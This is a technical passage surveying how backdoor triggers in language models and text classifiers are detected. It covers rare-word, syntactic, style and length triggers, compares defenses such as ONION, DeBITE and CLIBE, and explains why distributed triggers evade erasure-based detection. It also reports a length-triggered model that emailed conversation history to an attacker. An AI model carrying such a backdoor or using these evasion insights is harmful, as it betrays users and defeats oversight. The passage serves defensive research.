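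| Trigger | Malicious code | Bypassing safety training | Changing an attribute | Inserting content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sudo ocean | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ember glacier | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| beautiful butterfly gone | 100% | 93% | 98% | 61% |

AUROC was at least 0.949 in every setting, so triggered inputs nearly always scored higher than clean ones, even where many triggered inputs stayed below the threshold. These figures are for flagging inputs, and Wang and colleagues didn't report how often UNMASK ranked a trigger token first for these phrases or whether it could find all the words in each phrase.

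The two sets of results are compatible, partly because Bullwinkel and colleagues checked whether the attack still worked, whereas UNMASK measures how far the model's predictions move. Suppose masking one word of a phrase lowers the probability of the first malicious token from 0.999 to 0.9. The attack will still usually succeed, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.10 if we treat all other tokens as one alternative. The detection thresholds in the main UNMASK experiments ranged from 0.018 to 1.348, so this change could be enough to flag an input in some settings but not in others. A trigger word would go undetected in every setting only if masking it barely changed the predictions, as in the invented case where either word alone is enough to trigger the attack.

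UNMASK also combines erasure with a second measure. Its score multiplies a token's influence by how poorly the rest of the prompt explains the token, and "glacier" is a strange word in a coding request whether or not it is needed to trigger the backdoor. UNMASK flags an input if just one token scores high enough, so it can succeed even if it misses the other words of the phrase.

The weakest result, for attacks that insert content, fits this explanation. Influence alone was no better than guessing for these attacks even with the single trigger "sudo", so detection depended mainly on the second factor. That factor may be less reliable for phrases, because UNMASK masks one trigger word while the others stay in the prompt. If the model has learned that "beautiful" and "butterfly" precede "gone", it can predict "gone" from them, which makes the word look as if it belongs.

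It is also possible that these backdoors needed most of their words. Wang and colleagues didn't test partial phrases, and the models Bullwinkel and colleagues studied varied widely in their response to fragments. If LLaDA-8B had learned each phrase as a unit, masking any word would have stopped the attack, and detection would have been easy. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to delete each trigger word from the same inputs and record the change in the predictions and whether the attack still works.

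## Triggers carried by syntax, style or length

A trigger phrase consists of particular words, so erasing enough of them eventually disables the backdoor. Other backdoors respond to a property of the whole text and need no particular words:

- **Syntax:** the trigger is a sentence structure. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, used a subordinate clause followed by a comma and a main clause. "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure".
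- **Style:** the trigger is a manner of writing. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, give an example in the style of the Bible, where "This is an infuriating film" becomes "How dreadful this movie is".
- **Length:** the trigger is the number of tokens, for example 90 or more, whatever the text is about.

### Why single erasures change so little

Leave-one-out works only if removing a single token disables the backdoor. Deleting "child" or "pleasure" from the rewritten sentence leaves its structure unchanged. Deleting "when" changes the structure more, but the sentence still has two clauses separated by a comma, which the classifier may still react to. Some structures depend more on one word. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses a pattern that begins with an adverb, as in "Maliciously, write a script". Deleting the adverb and its comma leaves an ordinary request, so erasure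 might well find this trigger.

A style consists of many small choices of words and grammar. In an invented example, 16 words in a text each add 0.75 to the target label's logit minus the other label's, which together raise this gap from −4 to 8. The target label then has a probability of 0.9997. Erasing one of the words lowers this probability by about 0.0004, and an investigator would have to erase 11 of them to change the label. Measured on the logits, each word scores 0.75, but an ordinary opinion word could easily score higher.

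If a backdoor activates on texts of at least 90 tokens, deleting one token from a 120-token text doesn't turn it off. If the text has exactly 90 tokens, deleting any token turns the backdoor off, so the trigger adds the same amount to every token's score. Replacing a token with a mask doesn't change the length, so the trigger adds nothing to any score.

Perplexity doesn't help either, because the triggered text contains no stray word to remove, even when the rewrite is clumsy. In *BITE*, Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022) reported average naturalness scores of 0.79 for texts with a style trigger and only 0.39 for those with a syntactic trigger, but deleting one word from an awkward sentence seldom makes it natural.

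### Results for syntax and style

Several of the researchers who developed ONION also ran the first studies of syntactic and style triggers. In *Hidden Killer*, the syntactic trigger worked on 98% of film-review sentences classified by BERT, compared with 100% for inserted rare words. Against one defense, it still worked more than 90% of the time, while the success rate of inserted triggers fell to about 50%. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, the style trigger had a success rate above 90% in almost all cases, even with a defense in place.

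Gupta and colleagues compared their method, DeBITE, with five existing defenses on SST-2. They also tested a third kind of trigger, a set of ordinary words such as "just", "really" and "film" scattered through the text. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Defense | Biblical style | Syntax | Scattered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 49.9% | 66.2% |
| ONION | 35.8% | 57.0% | 60.3% |
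| STRIP | 30.7% | 52.4% | 62.9% |
| RAP | 26.7% | 47.8% | 63.2% |
| CUBE | 31.5% | 49.9% | 66.2% |
| BKI | 27.8% | 48.4% | 65.3% |
| DeBITE | 27.9% | 33.9% | 56.7% |

None of the five existing defenses lowered attack success by more than 6 percentage points. ONION raised attack success for style and syntax triggers, perhaps because its deletions garbled some sentences. It also lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Gupta and colleagues explain that the words associated with a style or a structure are scattered through the sentence, so a method that looks for one suspicious word finds little.

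However, the test was also unusual because the 5% of training texts that the attacker poisoned all had the target label already, so none were mislabeled. This weakened the attacks and probably made CUBE useless, since poisoned texts may be outliers inside the model only when they are mislabeled.

ONION also misses most syntactic triggers when the poisoned examples' labels are changed, as in ordinary poisoning. Li, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution*, using five sentence structures and three datasets. With BERT as the classifier, ONION flagged between 80% and nearly 100% of inputs containing rare trigger words, but only 2% to 25% of those with a syntactic trigger.

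*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* points out that a distinctive style, such as that of the Bible, can make a more effective backdoor trigger but is easier to spot as an outlier. Tests with biblical English may therefore make detection look easier than it would be with a subtler style.

### Length and the attribution test

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) studied length triggers in four recent language models. The attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time. Ordinary use can also activate such a backdoor, because a conversation gets longer with every turn. In one simulation, the model tried to email the conversation history to an attacker in 1% of trials with fewer than 500 tokens and 75% of those with at least 700.

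Wen and colleagues used integrated gradients to score tokens in two poisoned models, one triggered by the word "cf" and the other by text length. The scores were concentrated on "cf" in the first model, but in the second the higher scores were spread over the tokens around and after the point where the text crossed the length threshold. These tokens were ordinary words from a news report, so an investigator who tested the top-ranked one by insertion would learn nothing about the backdoor.

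Wen and colleagues treat this comparison as a diagnostic, not as proof of what causes the output. To test the cause, they changed the numbers that encode each token's position, using texts of 30 to 60 tokens on a model whose threshold was 90. Adding the same amount to every position left the share of texts that got the target label at 24%, about the rate expected without a backdoor. Doubling the distances between positions raised it to 82%, and tripling them raised it to 100%, with the words unchanged. Adding 50 padding tokens that the model ignores had no effect. The backdoor therefore responds to the distances between the tokens that the model attends to.

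Existing defenses had an effect only when they happened to change the length of the text. At its most aggressive setting, ONION lowered attack success from 100% to 90.5%, because its deletions shortened the texts from 100 tokens to about 90 on average, putting some below the threshold. STRIP's success depended on the length of the original input. The version used here made copies of each input and mixed in other texts, which added about 60 tokens per copy. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, the copies were well above the threshold, and the entropy of the predictions was 0.01 for the poisoned model and 0.79 for a clean one. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the two models had nearly the same entropy. BAIT, a scanner that searches for suspicious outputs instead of triggers, found nothing.

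Length can also cause an insertion test to miss a trigger. Wen and colleagues trained another backdoor that activated only when a text began with "cf" and reached a minimum length. Leave-one-out could find "cf" in a long triggered text, but inserting it into short clean texts would have almost no effect, so the investigator would wrongly rule it out. The clean texts should therefore be about as long as the suspicious one.

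A defender who considers length as a possible trigger can test for it directly. Wen and colleagues suggest writing inputs with similar meanings at different lengths and looking for an abrupt change in the model's behavior. This could reveal the threshold length, but it would not identify a trigger token because the trigger is the length itself.

### Counting words across the training set

A syntactic trigger can affect word counts even though no word is the trigger. If every poisoned text begins with a subordinate clause, words such as "when" and "if" will appear unusually often with the target label. For a word w and a label, the deviation is

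z(w) = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where n is the number of training texts that contain w, p̂ is the share of those texts with the label, and p₀ is the label's share in the whole training set. Suppose half of all texts have the label. If 7 of the 12 texts containing a word have it, z is about 0.6. If 350 of 600 do, the share is still 58%, but z is 4.1. Chance seldom takes an unrelated word above 3.

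DeBITE computes z for every word and label, deletes all words that score above 3 from the training texts, and trains the classifier on the rest. It lowered the success rate of the syntactic trigger by 16 percentage points, far more than any other defense in the table, and reduced clean accuracy by about 1 point. It lowered the style trigger's success rate by less than 4 points, about as much as BKI and slightly less than RAP.

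He et al. treat poisoning as an extreme spurious correlation and discard whole texts instead of single words. They count two kinds of features, words and the paths from the top of a sentence's parse tree down to its words, and discard every training text that contains a feature with an extreme z-score. The table shows results for a syntactic trigger in 20% of the training data. The last column is the rate at which a clean model gives the target label to the same rewritten texts. OLID consists of tweets labeled offensive or not, and QNLI of questions paired with sentences that may answer them.

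| Dataset | Poisoned texts discarded | Clean texts discarded | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 99.5% | 26.5% | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| OLID | 98.8% | 24.1% | 99.9% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| QNLI | 99.5% | 10.2% | 99.1% | 19.1% | 3.9% |
| AG News | 92.8% | 32.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% |

The 59.3% attack success rate on OLID is almost the same as the clean model's, so it does not show that the filter failed. He and colleagues suspect that the rewriting damages some texts, which would inflate attack success everywhere. The filter did fail on AG News, where it missed about 7% of the poisoned texts, and the roughly 2% of poisoned data that remained was enough to keep the backdoor working. Clean accuracy hardly fell on any dataset, even though the filter discarded many clean texts.

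Counting words alone also reduced attack success when the attacker poisoned just 1% of the data, from 87% to 4% on QNLI but only from 76% to 38% on SST-2. Two defenses based on the model's internal representations had almost no effect on QNLI at that poisoning rate.

These methods need the training set, and they don't locate the trigger in an input. They produce a list of words correlated with a label, and a word such as "when" may be on the list only because the attacker's sentence structure requires it. He et al. did not test style triggers, and their parse-tree feature may not suit such triggers. According to *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), only a few studies have approached poisoning as spurious correlation, so other features remain to be explored.

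### Replacing the content or rewriting the text

Li, He and colleagues do nearly the opposite of leave-one-out: they keep the words most likely to carry a trigger and replace all the others. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep punctuation, rare words and function words such as "when", "the" and "of".
2. Replace every other word with one of the same part of speech that the classifier associates with a different label.
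3. Run the classifier on the new text, and repeat the replacement ten times with different random words.
4. Flag the input if the original label survives with a probability above 0.9 in more than eight of the ten versions.

The predicted label of a clean review should change when its content words change. When "A loving little film of considerable appeal" became "a cutting little crazy of mad drag", the prediction went from positive to negative. In a triggered sentence that began with "when", the method replaced "mind" with "anger" and "story" with "rumor", but the prediction stayed positive. The new sentences are nonsense, which would be a problem for an erasure score but matters less here because the method only checks whether the label stays the same.

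The comparison also included two methods that paraphrase the whole input, which should destroy the trigger and so change the label. The table gives averages over five syntactic triggers with BERT. The first figure in each cell is the share of triggered inputs flagged, and the second is the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged, calculated from the published precision.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | DBpedia |
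|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing content words | 97%; 10% | 96%; 4% | 98%; 4% |
| ONION | 6%; 8% | 11%; 3% | 8%; under 1% |
| Rewriting into a common sentence structure | 42%; 18% | 48%; 27% | 40%; 40% |
| Translating into French and back | 3%; 10% | 8%; 4% | 6%; 6% |

Replacing content words was the only method that worked well. Translating into French and back was close to useless, probably because it tends to keep clause order. Rewriting into a fixed structure removed the trigger more often, but on DBpedia it flagged clean inputs as often as triggered ones.

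*Probe before You Talk* (2025), a study of backdoors in chatbots, describes a similar defense that translates a request into German and back, then compares the answers. This relies on the trigger being lost in translation while the meaning survives, but a syntactic trigger can easily survive too. A paraphrase also changes many things at once, so even when the output changes, the user doesn't learn which of them mattered.

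Replacing content words gives more information, since a label that stays the same must depend on something the method kept. Li, He and colleagues also identified the trigger structure by parsing the flagged sentences that had the most common label and choosing the most frequent structure, which was correct in every test. This requires a collection of triggered inputs, because a single flagged sentence isn't enough to show that its structure determines the label.

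The method assumes that the trigger is not in the content words. This assumption fits sentence structures and inserted strings such as "cf", but a style depends partly on vocabulary. Replacing a biblical word with a modern one may remove the feature that triggers the backdoor.

### Inspecting the model instead of the input

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looks for the backdoor in the model's weights, so it needs neither a triggered input nor a guess about the kind of trigger. It takes a few ordinary texts with one label and searches for a slight change to the weights that makes the model give them another label. It then runs the altered model on texts that weren't used in the search. In a clean model, the change affects these texts unevenly, but in a poisoned one it tends to switch on the backdoor, which pushes nearly all of them strongly toward the target label. CLIBE repeats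 this for every pair of labels and flags the model if the effect is uniform enough for at least one pair.

The table compares it with DBS, which tries to reconstruct a trigger by searching for words that change the label. Each figure is the share of poisoned models detected, averaged over BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. In the first row, the trigger is a continuation of the original text written by a language model, so the words differ every time.

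| Trigger | CLIBE | DBS |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 97% | 68% |
| Style | 95% | 25% |
| Syntax | 89% | 20% |

DBS does badly on style and syntax triggers because it assumes that some fixed set of words will activate the backdoor in most texts. CLIBE wrongly flagged about 3% of clean models. Syntax triggers were the hardest for it to detect, especially when the backdoor worked only on texts from one class, where it detected 58% of the poisoned models.

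Zeng and colleagues also checked 49 popular models on Hugging Face and flagged one. At a 3% false-positive rate, 49 clean models would produce one or two flags on average, so the flag alone is weak evidence. They sent Hugging Face further evidence of the flagged model's behavior.

CLIBE indicates whether a model probably contains a backdoor and which label the backdoor favors, but not what the trigger is or which inputs contain it. It also needs access to the model's weights. BDMMT, the defense by Wei and colleagues that randomly changes the parameters, identifies individual inputs that contain a trigger, but not which part of the input is responsible. It caught about 70% of inputs with a style trigger on SST-2 and 76% on AG News, a smaller share than for other triggers.

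Changing the model can weaken a backdoor without locating the trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* tested such a defense on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and a syntactic trigger. Attack success was 23% afterward, compared with 41% under a defense that did not change the model. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) still use the sentence structure from *Hidden Killer* as a test case.

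### Signs of a distributed trigger

An investigator who has only the model and a suspicious input can still look for signs that the trigger is distributed. The most basic sign is an anomalous output with a flat score profile, where no single erasure changes the probability much. If a classifier labels an enthusiastic review negative and the profile is flat, something other than one word is probably responsible. A flat profile is not informative without an anomalous output, because a long, hostile review also produces one.

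Scores that change with the erasure method are another sign that syntax, style or length carries the trigger. If a text is just long enough to activate a length trigger, deleting any word lowers the probability of the target label, while masking a word barely changes it because the length stays the same. The two methods can also disagree because erasing a word damages the sentence, so the investigator should check how much they differ on clean texts of the same length.

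The output may also stay the same when any one token is deleted but change when the text is paraphrased. Redundant trigger words produce this result too, since a paraphrase can remove all of them at once. To narrow down the cause, the investigator can write one version that keeps the wording but changes the length, another that keeps the length but changes the sentence structure, and a third that changes only the style. Each version must keep the meaning, and a clean model can help check this if one is available. In the OLID experiment, a clean classifier labeled 59% of the rewritten offensive tweets harmless, so a changed label after a rewrite may be unrelated to a backdoor.

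An input may still contain a trigger even if none of these signs appears. A flat profile is not evidence of safety, because a harmless 120-token text can have the same erasure scores as one that activates a backdoor by being longer than 90 tokens.
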